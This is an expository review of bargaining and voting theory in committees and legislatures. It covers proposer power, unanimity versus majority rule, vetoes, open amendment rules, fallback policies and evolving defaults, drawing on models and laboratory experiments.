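Several studies find that holding the Council presidency benefits a government. Thomson (2008), in *The Council Presidency in the European Union*, found that decisions were significantly more favourable to the government that held the presidency when they were adopted. Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, also found that holding the office helped in the final stages of legislation, after accounting for the voting threshold, the type of proposal, its importance and the support of EU institutions. *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making* (2007) reports that the office increases a government's bargaining power only in those final stages. Tallberg, in *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, used six case studies to argue that the presidency gives its holder real power in negotiations. Häge, in a later review,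 accepts that holders can use both kinds of power under some conditions, but leaves open how large and how common the effects are.

The benefit is confined to the final stages, as one would expect if control of the text matters most when governments are about to decide on it. The fixed order also helps researchers, because governments do not obtain the presidency through influence, as a member of Congress might obtain a committee chair. But the government holding the presidency has some control over which laws the Council finishes during its term. Some of the measured advantage could therefore come from giving priority to laws whose text already suits it, rather than from changing the text.

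The Council differs from the model in ways that should make a total victory for the proposer rare. The European Commission drafts the original bill, and the European Parliament must also agree to most laws, so the presidency's text is not a final offer. Governments often look for consensus even when a qualified majority would be enough. This brings the Council closer to a unanimity rule, under which knowing who will propose next gives the current proposer little advantage.

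The rules are also looser than in the model. Häge, in *Bargaining power in informal decision-making in the Council of the European Union*, describes how officials do most of the negotiating in working parties and committees, under unwritten rules that grew out of practice. Other governments can insist on the formal rules if a presidency abuses its position. Häge argues that they have little reason to do so over the schedule, which does them little harm, but good reason when the presidency skews the text in its own favour.

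The government holding the presidency keeps the drafting role after a compromise fails. It can redraft many times during its six months, so for most of its term it is also the likely next proposer. Other governments have little reason to wait for its successor until near the end of the term. Even then, the successor may not start afresh, because groups of three consecutive presidencies agree on a common 18-month programme.

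The rotation gives governments equal turns, but with 27 members, each one's turn comes only once every thirteen and a half years. The laws that reach their final stage in one half-year may also matter much more than those in another.

### Open procedures and equal power

A published order lets members prepare and prevents a chair from quietly favouring friends. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that secretive procedures invite corruption, but in their model, announcing the next proposer concentrates power in the current one. Risk-averse members would all prefer an unpredictable order if they chose before learning who proposes first. Each of five equal members expects 20 cents of a dollar on average either way, but with a published order one of them gets the whole dollar.

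A committee can avoid much of this conflict by publishing each member's chance of proposing and waiting until after the vote on the current proposal to hold the draw in public. Everyone can then check that the draw was fair, and nobody knows its outcome while voting. This also limits what a chair can reveal to allies beforehand.

Drawing the next proposer at the last moment leaves the winner little time to write a proposal. A shortlist would give likely winners time to prepare, but everyone would also learn who will not be next. In a committee of five, a shortlist of two would be enough for the current proposer to keep the whole dollar. Asking all five members to prepare a draft takes more work but doesn't reveal who might be next.

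A committee that makes many decisions can also combine the two methods by rotating who proposes first on each decision and drawing lots only if that proposal fails. The next member's turn must begin only after the current decision is settled. Everyone then proposes first equally often and knows when to prepare. With five patient members, the first proposer keeps 60 cents, as under an ordinary lottery. If the committee instead draws later proposers without replacement, in a draw that ends after five rounds, the first proposer keeps about 50 cents.

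The Irvine results suggest that inexperienced members may gain little from keeping the next proposer secret, since proposers there did not exploit advance notice. Secrecy is likely to matter more in a committee whose members can work out who would accept a small share in return for a vote, and who expect their colleagues to do the same.

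## Voting thresholds and the right to amend

An equal lottery for choosing the proposer determines the price of a vote, and the quota determines how many votes the proposer has to buy. In a committee of five with δ at 0.8, each vote costs δ/5, or 16 cents, under any quota. The table gives the proposer's share in cents.

| Votes needed | Members paid | Members left out | Proposer's share, δ = 0.8 | Proposer's share, patient members |
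|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 68 | 60 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 52 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 20 |

Under unanimity, the proposer pays δ/*n* to each other member and keeps 1 − δ(*n* − 1)/*n*. The proposer's premium over each other member is therefore 1 − δ, whatever the size of the committee. It comes entirely from the cost of delay, because the proposer can no longer leave anyone out. If members are perfectly patient (δ = 1), the premium disappears and everyone gets 1/*n*. In an assembly of 101 members with δ at 0.9, the proposer keeps 11 cents of each dollar, while the others get less than one cent each.

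### What unanimity costs

Buchanan and Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that someone choosing a voting rule should weigh the risk of suffering from decisions that others impose against the time and effort of reaching a decision. A higher quota lowers that risk, which reaches zero under unanimity, but it also makes it more tempting to hold out for a better deal. Hoffer and Niederjohn quote Buchanan and Tullock's remark that the rewards to holdouts would be "directly proportionate to their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness".

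In the stationary equilibrium, no member holds out in this way, because the first proposal passes under any quota. In practice, a proposer cannot be sure what each member will accept. Suppose each of the other members has a 90 percent chance of accepting a given offer, independently of the rest. A proposal that requires unanimity then passes 81 percent of the time in a group of three, 53 percent in a group of seven and about 6 percent in a group of 27.

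Unanimity also protects any member who benefits from the reversion point. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol draw lots to make a single proposal for dividing a dollar, and that if it fails, Carol gets 70 cents and the others get nothing. Under majority rule, whoever wins the draw can take the whole dollar, so each member expects 33 cents. Under unanimity, Alice or Bob would have to give Carol 70 cents, and Carol would still take everything if she won. She therefore expects 80 cents and the others 10 each, even though all three have the same chance of proposing.

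However, agreeing quickly can leave the group worse off. Suppose that three patient members can divide a dollar now or $1.30 in the next round, with the amount fixed after that. Each can expect 43 cents by waiting. Under majority rule, Alice, the proposer, can buy Bob's vote for 43 cents today and keep 57, so she settles at once and the group loses 30 cents. Under unanimity, she would also have to pay Carol and would keep only 13 cents, so she would wait. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites a general result by Eraslan and Merlo (2002) that majority rule can lead to premature agreement when the amount may grow, while unanimity does not.

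### Majority and unanimity in the laboratory

Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested Buchanan and Tullock's argument with 48 students at Oxford. Groups of three divided £20, which shrank by 10 percent after each failed round. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity, and everyone played 15 games in changing groups. In each round, every member wrote a proposal and voted on all three, and the computer then picked which proposal counted. This let Miller and Vanberg observe many more votes than if only one member had proposed.

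In the first round, 87 percent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity. With a 10 percent loss from each failure, first-round rejections would cost an average group 1.3 percent of its money under majority rule and 3 percent under unanimity. These losses are small compared with the difference in how the two rules divided the money. Under unanimity, 99 percent of proposers asked for between 31 and 40 percent of the money, close to an equal split and slightly less than the predicted 38 to 40 percent. Under majority rule, more than three quarters of the proposals in the last ten games gave one member nothing. In those proposals, the proposer's partner received 42 percent on average, compared with the predicted 30 or 31 percent.

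Some members also seemed harder to satisfy under unanimity. When offered almost exactly what waiting was worth in theory, 64 percent of voters refused under unanimity and 48 percent under majority rule. For higher offers, the rule made no difference. Miller and Vanberg suggest that a member who votes no under majority rule risks getting nothing in the next round, while a member with a veto does not. But members gained little by holding out. In the 22 cases Miller and Vanberg could follow under unanimity, members rejected an average of 28 percent and were offered an average of 32 percent in the next round. If each figure is a share of the money then available, the average offer rose from £5.60 to £5.76.

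In a later experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2015) compared groups of three with groups of seven. The 101 students divided £20 in the small groups and £50 in the large ones, and the money halved after each failed vote. The table covers all first-round proposals.

| Group size | Rule | Proposals passed | Proposer's predicted share | Average share proposers asked for |
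|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Majority | 88% | 83% | 40% |
| 3 | Unanimity | 74% | 66% | 36% |
| 7 | Majority | 75% | 76% | 25% |
| 7 | Unanimity | 67% | 52% | 18% |

Unanimity again caused more delay than majority rule, but the difference was no larger in groups of seven, contrary to Buchanan and Tullock's expectation. The experiment also did not confirm that individuals become more stubborn. In the large groups, members who were offered something less than an equal share accepted it 75 percent of the time under unanimity and 51 percent under majority rule. In the small groups, the figures were 57 and 54 percent. Miller and Vanberg attribute the failures to agree to the number of people whose consent was needed, to members who rejected less than an equal share, and to proposers in large groups, who demanded more relative to an equal share.

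The evidence that groups take longer to agree under unanimity is therefore stronger than the evidence that holding out causes the delay. However, these groups could not talk, and much real holding out happens in conversation. In another experiment, *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of talk before a proposal raised the chance that the game would end without one, but groups that needed unanimity still talked longer.

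### One member with a veto

Some committees give a veto to only one member, such as a president or a major funder. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol have equal chances of proposing and a proposal needs two votes, one of which must be Alice's. Bob and Carol can each do without the other, but neither can do without Alice. When Alice proposes, she can choose whichever of them is cheaper. Solving for the stationary equilibrium as before gives her an expected share of

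(2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ).

Alice's expected share is 43 cents of a dollar if δ is 0.5, 73 cents if it is 0.9, and almost the whole dollar if the members are very patient. An equal lottery therefore does little to restrain a patient veto holder. When δ is 0.9, a committee would have to cut Alice's chance of proposing to about 8 percent to bring her expected share down to a third.

If she could never propose, her veto would gain her nothing in this model. The others would offer her only δ times what she expected from the next round, and only zero equals δ times itself. Her veto would have value if blocking left her with something of value, as it did for Carol in the earlier example.

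In *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, McCarty (2000) studied how such rights combine. According to student notes on Wikisum (*McCarty*), he found that a veto helps only members patient enough to use it, and that vetoes stop mattering when proposal rights are distributed very unequally. Both findings agree with the calculation above. According to the same notes, members with identical vetoes lose their advantage if they must compete for a place in the same coalition.

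Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) studied groups of three in which one member had a veto, with a discount factor δ of 0.95 or 0.5. Miller and Vanberg report that veto players received larger shares than other members, whether or not they were the proposer, and that groups with a veto player took longer to agree. The theory predicts no delay even with a veto player.

A veto also remains valuable when everyone knows who will propose next. In Ali and colleagues' model, the current proposer may then have to share with members who have vetoes but still gives nothing to anyone else.

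### Letting another member amend the proposal

A committee can also restrain the proposer by letting someone else change the text before the vote. In Baron and Ferejohn's version of the open rule, another member is drawn at random after the proposal is made, with everyone except the proposer equally likely to be chosen. That member can either call a vote on the proposal or offer an amendment, which may replace the whole text.

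If the winner of the draw calls a vote and the proposal fails, the committee starts again with a new proposer. If the winner offers an amendment, the members choose between it and the current proposal. The preferred text goes forward to the next round, where another draw decides who may amend it or call a vote. Everyone loses some value with each new round.

This second draw means Alice has to offer more to win support. Under a closed rule, Bob compares her offer with a one-in-five chance of proposing after a rejection. Under the open rule, if he wins the draw, he can replace her proposal with his own and take over her position one round later, so she has to offer him δ times the value of that position.

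With five members, simple majority rule and a discount factor δ of 0.8, Baron and Ferejohn's open-rule equilibrium gives the proposer, Alice, 52 cents of a dollar and her two partners 24 cents each. Under a closed rule, the shares would be 68 and 16 cents. The partners' share depends on the value of Alice's position. Her two partners would call a vote and the two members she left out would amend, so she has an even chance of getting her 52 cents. That chance is worth 26 cents, and she can expect about 4 more from later rounds if someone replaces her text. Her position is therefore worth 30 cents, and a partner who could take it over after a delay wants 80 percent of that, or 24 cents.

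Alice could reduce the risk of an amendment by paying a third member 24 cents. Her chance of an immediate vote would rise from a half to three quarters, but her own share would fall to 28 cents. She could expect only about 23 cents from this offer, so she prefers to take the risk. Half of all proposals then lead to another round. The average delay is one round, and the members together can expect only 83 cents of the original dollar. If they were much less patient, Alice would lose so much from delay that she would pay everyone to get an immediate vote.

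### Corrections to the open-rule analysis

Baron and Ferejohn's equilibrium is not the only one. Primo (2007), as Britz and Gersbach describe his work, showed that proposers can also choose randomly between coalitions. This changes what a proposer can expect to receive if an amendment replaces their proposal, and therefore how much they must offer others for their support. The effect can be small. In the five-member example, Britz and Gersbach's formulas for amendments that reshuffle the shares at random give the proposer 51 cents and each partner 25.

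Baron and Ferejohn assumed that a member who would vote for a proposal would also call the vote. Correcting this assumption matters more in large assemblies. Suppose Dan would rather amend Alice's proposal if he won the draw. If someone else calls the vote, he can no longer amend it, and he may vote yes because rejection would mean starting again. Alice can therefore offer a few members enough to call the vote and offer others less, enough only to win their votes.

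In the equilibria that Britz and Gersbach study, this becomes worthwhile for patient members once a committee has at least nine of them. The number of members willing to call a vote is then close to the square root of the committee's size. In an assembly of 51, a proposer gives 5.4 cents each to seven members who are willing to call a vote and about 2 cents each to 18 others, and keeps 27 cents. If the proposer instead had to persuade 25 members to call a vote, as Baron and Ferejohn's reasoning implies, the proposer would keep only about 6 cents under the same formulas.

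Paying so few members to call a vote also lengthens the bargaining. Only seven of the 50 other members would call one, so each proposal has a 14 percent chance of reaching a vote. The table compares the two rules in an assembly of 51, with money in cents.

| δ | Rule | Proposer's share when a proposal passes | Average delay in rounds | Value the members can expect in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
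| 0.02 | Closed | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.02 | Open | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | Closed | 76 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | Open | 47 | 4 | 33 |
| Almost 1 | Closed | 51 | 0 | 100 |
| Almost 1 | Open | 27 | 6.1 | Almost 100 |

When δ is 0.5, the open rule wastes so much that it leaves even the members it should protect worse off than a closed rule would. Once the first proposer is known, each of the others can expect 0.49 cents under a closed rule and 0.47 under an open one. Britz and Gersbach suggest that a large assembly could let a small, representative committee decide under an open rule and then vote once on the result. This relies on the committee being representative, since the rest of the assembly could not amend its text.

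The results on long delays come from a simplified game in which an amendment replaces the proposal without a vote. The same equilibria also exist in the original game, but other kinds may exist there too. An open rule can therefore cause long delays, but it may not always do so.

### An experiment with both rules

Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003) compared closed and open rules in an experiment with students at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon. Groups of five divided $25, which shrank by 20 percent after each round without agreement. Four groups used each rule, and most played 15 games. Under the open rule, everyone wrote down whether they would amend the proposal or call a vote, and a die roll determined whose choice counted.

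| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share in first-round proposals, last five games | $17 | $9–10 | $13 | $6–7 |
| First-round failures, all games | 0% | 4% | 50% | 25% |
| First-round failures, last five games | 0% | 0% | 50% | 13% |

The open rule reduced the proposer's share, as predicted, but caused less delay than predicted because proposers included more members than the theory predicts. By the last five games, 65 percent of closed-rule proposals gave almost nothing to two members, compared with 4 percent of open-rule proposals. Under the open rule, 44 percent of proposals left out one member, and 40 percent gave everyone at least $4.

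In theory, a partner under the open rule should insist on $6, but members almost always supported offers of $5. They chose to amend every time they were offered less than $4. Because support cost less than predicted, it made sense for proposers to include three or four others. Given what proposers actually asked for, doing so earned them about $6.10 on average, compared with about $5 when they included only two.

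The fall in the proposer's share therefore cost these groups little money. A 25 percent chance of losing a fifth of the money is an average loss of about 5 percent, and the average loss was below 3 percent in the last five games. But a group of five is too small to test Britz and Gersbach's main correction. In an assembly of 51, a proposer would have to pay 50 other people to give everyone a fair share, and nobody knows whether proposers would be as inclusive there.

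### Predictable amenders and limits on amendments

The open rule protects members who might be drawn to amend the proposal. If everyone knows who will be drawn, the proposer has to satisfy only that person. Ali and colleagues analyse a committee that knows one round ahead who will propose and who may amend. Suppose Bob will have the right to amend Alice's proposal. If he replaced it, he would be in her position one round later, so she must give him δ times her own share. The two shares add up to a dollar, so Alice keeps 1/(1 + δ) and Bob gets δ/(1 + δ).

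When δ is 0.8, Alice keeps 56 cents and Bob gets 44. Carol, Dan and Eve get nothing, because they can no longer expect anything from a rejection. This limits Alice's share more than a closed rule with a known next proposer, under which she would keep the whole dollar. But the right to amend now benefits only the person who holds it. If members are patient, Alice and Bob split the dollar equally, however many other members there are.

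Ali and colleagues propose having several reviewers, all of whom must decline to amend the text before the vote. With *k* reviewers, the proposer keeps 1/(1 + δ*k*). If all four other members review the text and δ is 0.8, the proposer keeps about 24 cents and each of the others gets about 19. The reviewers' names can be public because nobody is left out. As members become more patient, the shares approach equality, as they do under unanimity. However, a single reviewer can force another round by amending the text, so this procedure may also lead to the delays seen in the unanimity experiments.

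Many legislatures also limit how far an amendment may depart from the original bill. The US House of Representatives and about three quarters of state legislatures require amendments to be *germane*, which roughly means they must keep to the bill's subject and purpose. The Senate is more permissive. House leaders can also restrict amendments in other ways. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer cite figures showing that the proportion of House bills with restrictive rules rose from 15 percent in 1977–78 to 66 percent in 1991–92.

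Ali and colleagues model a germaneness rule as a limit on how much members' shares can change in total from the first proposal. Suppose Alice makes that proposal and the limit is 20 cents. Taking a cent from Alice and giving it to Bob counts as two cents of change, so amendments can take at most 10 cents from her. Even if all the other members review the text, there is an equilibrium in which agreement comes one round late and Alice keeps 90 cents. Repeated amendments cannot take more from her, because each is measured against her first proposal.

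How closely this fits a real legislature depends on which amendments its rules restrict. If a bill pays for a single bridge, an amendment that moves the money to a hospital elsewhere would probably break a germaneness rule, so the bridge's sponsor would be well protected. If the bill already funds 50 road projects, members may be able to move most of the money between them without changing the bill's subject. The proposer can therefore limit amendments by writing the bill more narrowly.

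## What happens if no proposal passes

A proposer who can block amendments must still offer a majority at least as much as they would get if the proposal failed. In most of the examples so far, everyone gets nothing if the proposal fails, which favours the proposer. In actual committees, last year's budget may continue, an old law may stay in force, or members may have outside options of different values.

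### How a bad fallback helps the proposer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed a single take-it-or-leave-it vote on one quantity, such as a school budget. A simple example illustrates their result. Suppose every member prefers policies closer to their own ideal. The median member, who has equally many colleagues on either side, wants a policy of 0, and the proposer wants 3. A proposal passes if it has the vote of the median member, who accepts anything no farther from 0 than the reversion point.

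| Policy if the proposal fails | What the median member accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 to 4 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 to 1 | 1 |

If the policy reverts to 4 when no proposal passes, the proposer gets her ideal policy of 3, because the median member prefers 3 to 4. If it reverts to 1, she can get no more than about 1. Her power depends on how far the reversion point is from the median member's ideal of 0, in either direction. Even a reversion point of −1, on the opposite side from her own ideal, lets her move the policy to 1.

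In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer is an official who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. In their example, a highway department must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay to replace it, so the department can build a more expensive one. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge that is worth building does not depend on the condition of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a sum that every voter considers too large.

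Oregon offered a natural test because a school district there could raise a certain sum without asking voters, and this sum was the fallback if they rejected a larger budget. It grew by 6 percent a year from a base that depended on the district's spending in 1916. A base of $10,000 would have grown to about $370,000 by 1978, but many districts had a base of zero or close to it. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low base would spend more, because rejecting the budget would leave their schools with almost no money. Letting a board raise some tax without a vote can therefore leave most voters better off.

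Oregon later changed the fallback. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, studied the years from 1987 to 1990, when a district whose voters rejected its budget could still spend at least as much as in the previous year. They found that this "safety net" sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

A rule meant to control spending can increase it. In the 1970s, the US Congress considered bills for zero-base budgeting, which would periodically require programmes to justify their whole budget from zero. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies if they controlled the proposals. Legislators who want to keep a programme may accept an inflated budget when the alternative is no programme.

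### When members have different fallbacks

On a policy scale, everyone faces the same reversion point, but when a committee divides money, failure can leave some members much better off than others. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol draw lots to decide who makes the only proposal for dividing a dollar, and that it needs two votes to pass. If it fails, Alice gets 10 cents, Bob 20 and Carol 40. The proposer buys the vote of whichever other member would get less if the proposal failed.

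| Proposer | Alice gets | Bob gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Bob | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Carol | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Expected share | 33 | 37 | 30 |

Carol has the best fallback but the smallest expected share, because Alice and Bob never offer her a share when they propose. If she got 19 cents instead of 40 when no proposal passed, Alice would buy her vote instead of Bob's, and Carol's expected share would rise to 36 cents.

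Under unanimity, the proposer cannot leave Carol out. Each member expects their fallback plus a third of the remaining 30 cents, which gives Alice 20 cents, Bob 30 and Carol 50. Members therefore have an incentive to exaggerate their fallback under unanimity, while those with a high fallback have an incentive to understate it under majority rule.

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, analyse a longer game in which a failed proposal may end the negotiations. Suppose a failure is equally likely to end the talks or lead to a new proposer being drawn, and members lose nothing else from delay. To win a member's vote, the proposer must then offer an amount halfway between the member's fallback and what that member expects from another round. The stationary equilibrium gives the following expected shares.

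| Member | Fallback | Majority, one round | Majority, even chance of another round | Unanimity, either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 33 | 42 | 20 |
| Bob | 20 | 37 | 34 | 30 |
| Carol | 40 | 30 | 25 | 50 |

When another round is possible, Alice's low fallback becomes an advantage. Bob and Carol both choose her as their partner, and because she can expect the same in later rounds, the price of her vote rises from 10 cents to 26. This is still slightly below Bob's 27 and well below Carol's 32. Miller and colleagues prove that under any rule that doesn't require unanimity, expected shares either fall as the fallback improves or first rise and then fall. Each of the two majority columns shows one of these patterns.

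In an experiment with groups of three, a high fallback was an advantage under unanimity, as predicted. Under majority rule, proposers were more likely to exclude the member with the highest fallback, but that member did not consistently earn less on average. A few unexpected choices of partner could explain this. If Alice in the one-round example paid Carol 40 cents half of the time instead of always paying Bob 20, Carol's expected share would rise from 30 to 37 cents, the highest of the three.

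Diermeier and Gailmard (2006), in *Self-Interest, Inequality, and Entitlement in Majoritarian Decision-Making*, tested a one-round game. They randomly assigned subjects to be a proposer or one of two types of voter, and told everyone what each of them would receive if the proposal failed. They mainly varied this fallback amount for the proposer. A purely selfish proposer should ignore her fallback as long as a deal pays her more, since the amount she must offer for a vote depends only on the voters' fallbacks.

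Subjects responded strongly to changes in the fallbacks, as if these amounts were a basic entitlement. Neither self-interest, nor a preference for equal shares, nor a dislike of inequality explained the results well. According to Agranov and colleagues, proposers in this experiment had only a slight tendency to choose the voter with the lower fallback, while those at Caltech and UC Irvine usually chose that voter. If members see fallbacks as entitlements, some may feel that Carol deserves part of her 40 cents even when they do not need her vote. This would give her protection that the theory leaves out.

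### When each decision becomes the next fallback

So far the fallback has been fixed. For many public programmes, it is whatever the legislature decided last time, which makes it an *evolving default*. Entitlement programmes such as Social Security, for example, continue until Congress changes them. They made up more than 60 percent of US federal spending in 2007 (Diermeier and Fong 2008, *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*).

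Kalandrakis found an equilibrium in which an evolving default discourages moderation, even though a member who takes too much today creates a bad fallback for the day someone else proposes. He solved the three-member case in *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (2001), a draft of *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game* (2004). The committee divides a new dollar in every period, and members receive their shares in that period. Each member has an equal chance of proposing, and a rejection repeats the previous division. The table shows the equilibrium when δ is 0.9 and the committee starts from an equal split. Shares are in cents, in the order Alice, Bob, Carol.

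| Previous division | If Alice proposes | If Bob proposes | If Carol proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33, 33, 33 | 77, 23, 0 | 0, 77, 23 | 23, 0, 77 |
| 77, 23, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 23, 77 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 0, 100 |

Suppose Alice proposes first. Bob accepts 23 cents even though he would get 33 if the proposal failed. He makes up the difference in later periods, because Carol will have to buy his vote if she proposes next.

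In the second period, Alice or Bob can take the whole dollar with Carol's vote. Carol gets nothing in that period whether or not the proposal passes, but she votes for it because it would improve her position if she proposes next. If the previous division stayed in place, she would have to pay Bob 23 cents, but if one person held everything, she could take the whole dollar herself. This improvement in her prospects is worth about 8 cents to her today.

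If Carol proposes in the second period instead, she pays Bob and keeps 77 cents, which leaves Alice with nothing. Alice is then in Carol's earlier position, and the committee again has a two-thirds chance of reaching a winner-take-all division in the next period. Once it does, two members always get nothing if a proposal fails, so every proposer can take the whole dollar. Kalandrakis calculates that the committee takes at most two and a half periods on average to reach this point, whatever the initial division.

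Each member can still expect a third of the money in the long run, but the lottery no longer reduces what a proposer takes in a single period the way it does when each new dollar has a fixed fallback of zero. Kalandrakis suggests this may help explain why legislatures often decide budgets under a fixed fallback, even one of zero spending.

In committees of five or more, the change is faster and certain. Kalandrakis proves that an equilibrium exists in which every proposer after the first two periods takes the whole dollar, whatever the initial division, the discount factor or the recognition probabilities. By the third period, so many members have nothing that any proposer can win a majority without giving money to anyone else. Each member's long-run share therefore equals their chance of proposing. A member who proposes half of the time receives half of the money, whereas in a three-member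 committee with patient members and a fixed fallback of zero, a member with the same chance of proposing receives only a third.

The result also applies to a permanent proposer. Suppose Alice makes every proposal in a committee of five, δ is 0.9, and the initial division gives her nothing and the others 25 cents each. In the first period she offers two of them about 45 cents each and keeps only 9. They accept because this is much more than they have now, and because Alice may choose other partners if they refuse. The other two are left with nothing, so Alice can use their votes to take the whole dollar in every later period. McKelvey's chair could lead a committee to almost any outcome if its members looked only at the current vote, but in this equilibrium Alice ends up with everything even though the members look ahead.

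### Why the outcome may be less extreme

The equilibrium depends on how much members value small shares. If the first few cents matter far more than the rest, a proposer may prefer a moderate division that protects her when someone else proposes. With five members who are equally likely to propose and a δ of 0.9, Kalandrakis's conditions for the extreme strategies still hold if satisfaction rises with the square root of a member's share, as in the earlier example of cautious members. They fail if it rises with the fourth root, which makes the first 6 cents of a dollar worth as much as the other 94. A dislike of risk strengthens the proposer in the ordinary Baron–Ferejohn game, but under an evolving default a strong enough dislike of risk can weaken her.

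Even members who value every cent equally could behave differently. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol keep any equal split between two of them once they reach it. From any other division, the next proposer moves to one of these splits. If one member holds more than half, the other two choose each other as partners.

Suppose Alice and Bob have 50 cents each and Carol offers Alice the whole dollar for one period, hoping to reopen the split. With δ at 0.9, the existing split is worth $5 to Alice over all periods, while Carol's offer is worth only $2.50. Alice would get a dollar now, but with a two-thirds chance Bob or Carol would propose next and share every later dollar without her. She therefore refuses, and so would Bob. No member can gain by acting differently, provided that indifferent members leave a settled split alone.

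In this equilibrium, proposing brings no advantage once the first split is in place. But the member whom the first proposer leaves out gets nothing in any period, even when later drawn to propose. Kalandrakis's equilibrium has the same lottery, but there members' payoffs even out over time. Bowen and Zahran (2012) and Anesi and Seidmann (2015) also construct equilibria that sustain compromise under evolving defaults.

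Taking turns as proposer does not remove this uncertainty. Kalandrakis describes a study by Epple and Riordan (1987) in which three members alternate as proposer and each division stays in place if the next proposal fails. If members can respond to past behaviour, at least two radically different sequences of divisions are possible.

Experimental evidence suggests that proposers do less well than in the extreme equilibrium. Battaglini and Palfrey tested a version of Kalandrakis's game in which members dislike risk, in work first circulated in 2007 and published in 2012. According to Diermeier and Fong, Battaglini and Palfrey found that proposing was valuable but gave proposers far less power than the theory predicts.

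### The last proposer and the right to reconsider

A committee may also revise a policy several times before any version takes effect, as when a bill passes several votes before becoming law. Each successful proposal replaces the default, but only the last one takes effect. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006) study this procedure with a fixed number of rounds and an order of proposers that everyone knows. As Diermeier and Fong describe the result, the last proposer can pass her favourite policy under fairly weak conditions.

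Suppose five members are dividing a dollar and, before the last round, the default gives Alice and Bob 50 cents each. If Eve makes the final proposal, she can take the whole dollar with the votes of Carol and Dan, who have nothing to lose because they get nothing under the default. Nobody can propose again, so Alice and Bob end up with nothing despite their earlier success.

When committee members take turns revising a draft, the last proposer has the advantage, unlike in the Baron–Ferejohn game, where the first proposer has it because passing a proposal ends the bargaining. Such a committee should therefore also rotate the final turn or assign it by lot. If a chair can decide when to stop, she can wait until an ally has revised the text and then close the session.

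Diermeier and Fong show that the result can be quite different if nobody knows which round will be the last. In their model, one person makes every proposal and can keep revising the default until she no longer wants to change it, but after each round there is a small chance that the session will end. In their example, Alice proposes how to divide six indivisible dollars, and the initial default gives her 1, Bob 2 and Carol 3.

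If Alice could make only one proposal, she would offer Bob 2 dollars, give Carol nothing and keep 4. But when she is likely to propose again, Bob cannot safely accept, because once Carol has nothing, Alice can use Carol's vote to take his 2 dollars as well. Bob therefore insists that Carol keep at least 2 dollars, even though he does not care about her. In equilibrium, each gets 2 dollars, so Alice would be better off if she could promise not to propose again.

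This mutual protection does not always cover everyone. In Diermeier and Fong's second example, five members divide ten dollars, and the default gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first member proposes. With a single proposal, she would keep 7. With reconsideration, she keeps 4, the next three members get 2 each, and the fifth gets nothing, despite having the most under the default. If the first member took money from one of the three, she could later use that member's vote and the fifth member's to take money from the other two. All three therefore have reason to defend each other's shares.

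Alice took everything as permanent proposer in Kalandrakis's model but only a third of the money in Diermeier and Fong's first example. One important difference is when members receive their shares. In Kalandrakis's model, Alice can pay two members generously in the first period, and they keep that money even though they get nothing later. In Diermeier and Fong's model, which allows reconsideration, only the final division counts, so a generous offer is worthless if Alice is likely to replace it.

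However, the right to reconsider does not guarantee a moderate outcome. Diermeier and Fong also find equilibria in which the proposer chooses partners at random and takes almost everything through a series of proposals. These equilibria disappear if the legislature must first agree to put the policy on its agenda. That vote lets members refuse to reopen a settled division before the proposer can offer some of them a new deal.

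### When a random draw still restrains the proposer

With a fixed fallback, the effect of a random draw depends on how likely a rejection is to lead to another draw. Suppose three patient members have the same fallback *r*, and that negotiations end after a rejection with probability *b*. If they continue, each member can expect a third of the dollar from the new draw. The proposer must therefore offer *br* + (1 − *b*)/3 for a vote, and she keeps the rest. The table gives her share in cents.

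| Chance that a rejection ends the talks | Fallback of 0 each | Fallback of 10 each | Fallback of 30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 50% | 83 | 78 | 68 |
| 100% | 100 | 90 | 70 |

The prospect of another draw reduces the proposer's share most when the fallback is bad. With a fallback of zero, it can reduce that share by a third of the dollar. With a fallback of 30 cents each, the reduction is only 3 cents, because a voter can already expect almost as much from the fallback as from another draw. A committee that cannot draw again after a deadline could therefore restrain its proposer by agreeing on a reasonable fallback for every member.

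The size of the fallback is not all that matters if the current proposal can change it for future decisions. Uncertainty about who will propose next may then have little effect on the current proposer. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, study an agenda setter whose policy becomes the next status quo and who does not know who will later have the power to propose or veto changes. She holds back when the future proposer and veto holder are likely to agree, whether for or against reform. Otherwise she pursues her short-run interests.

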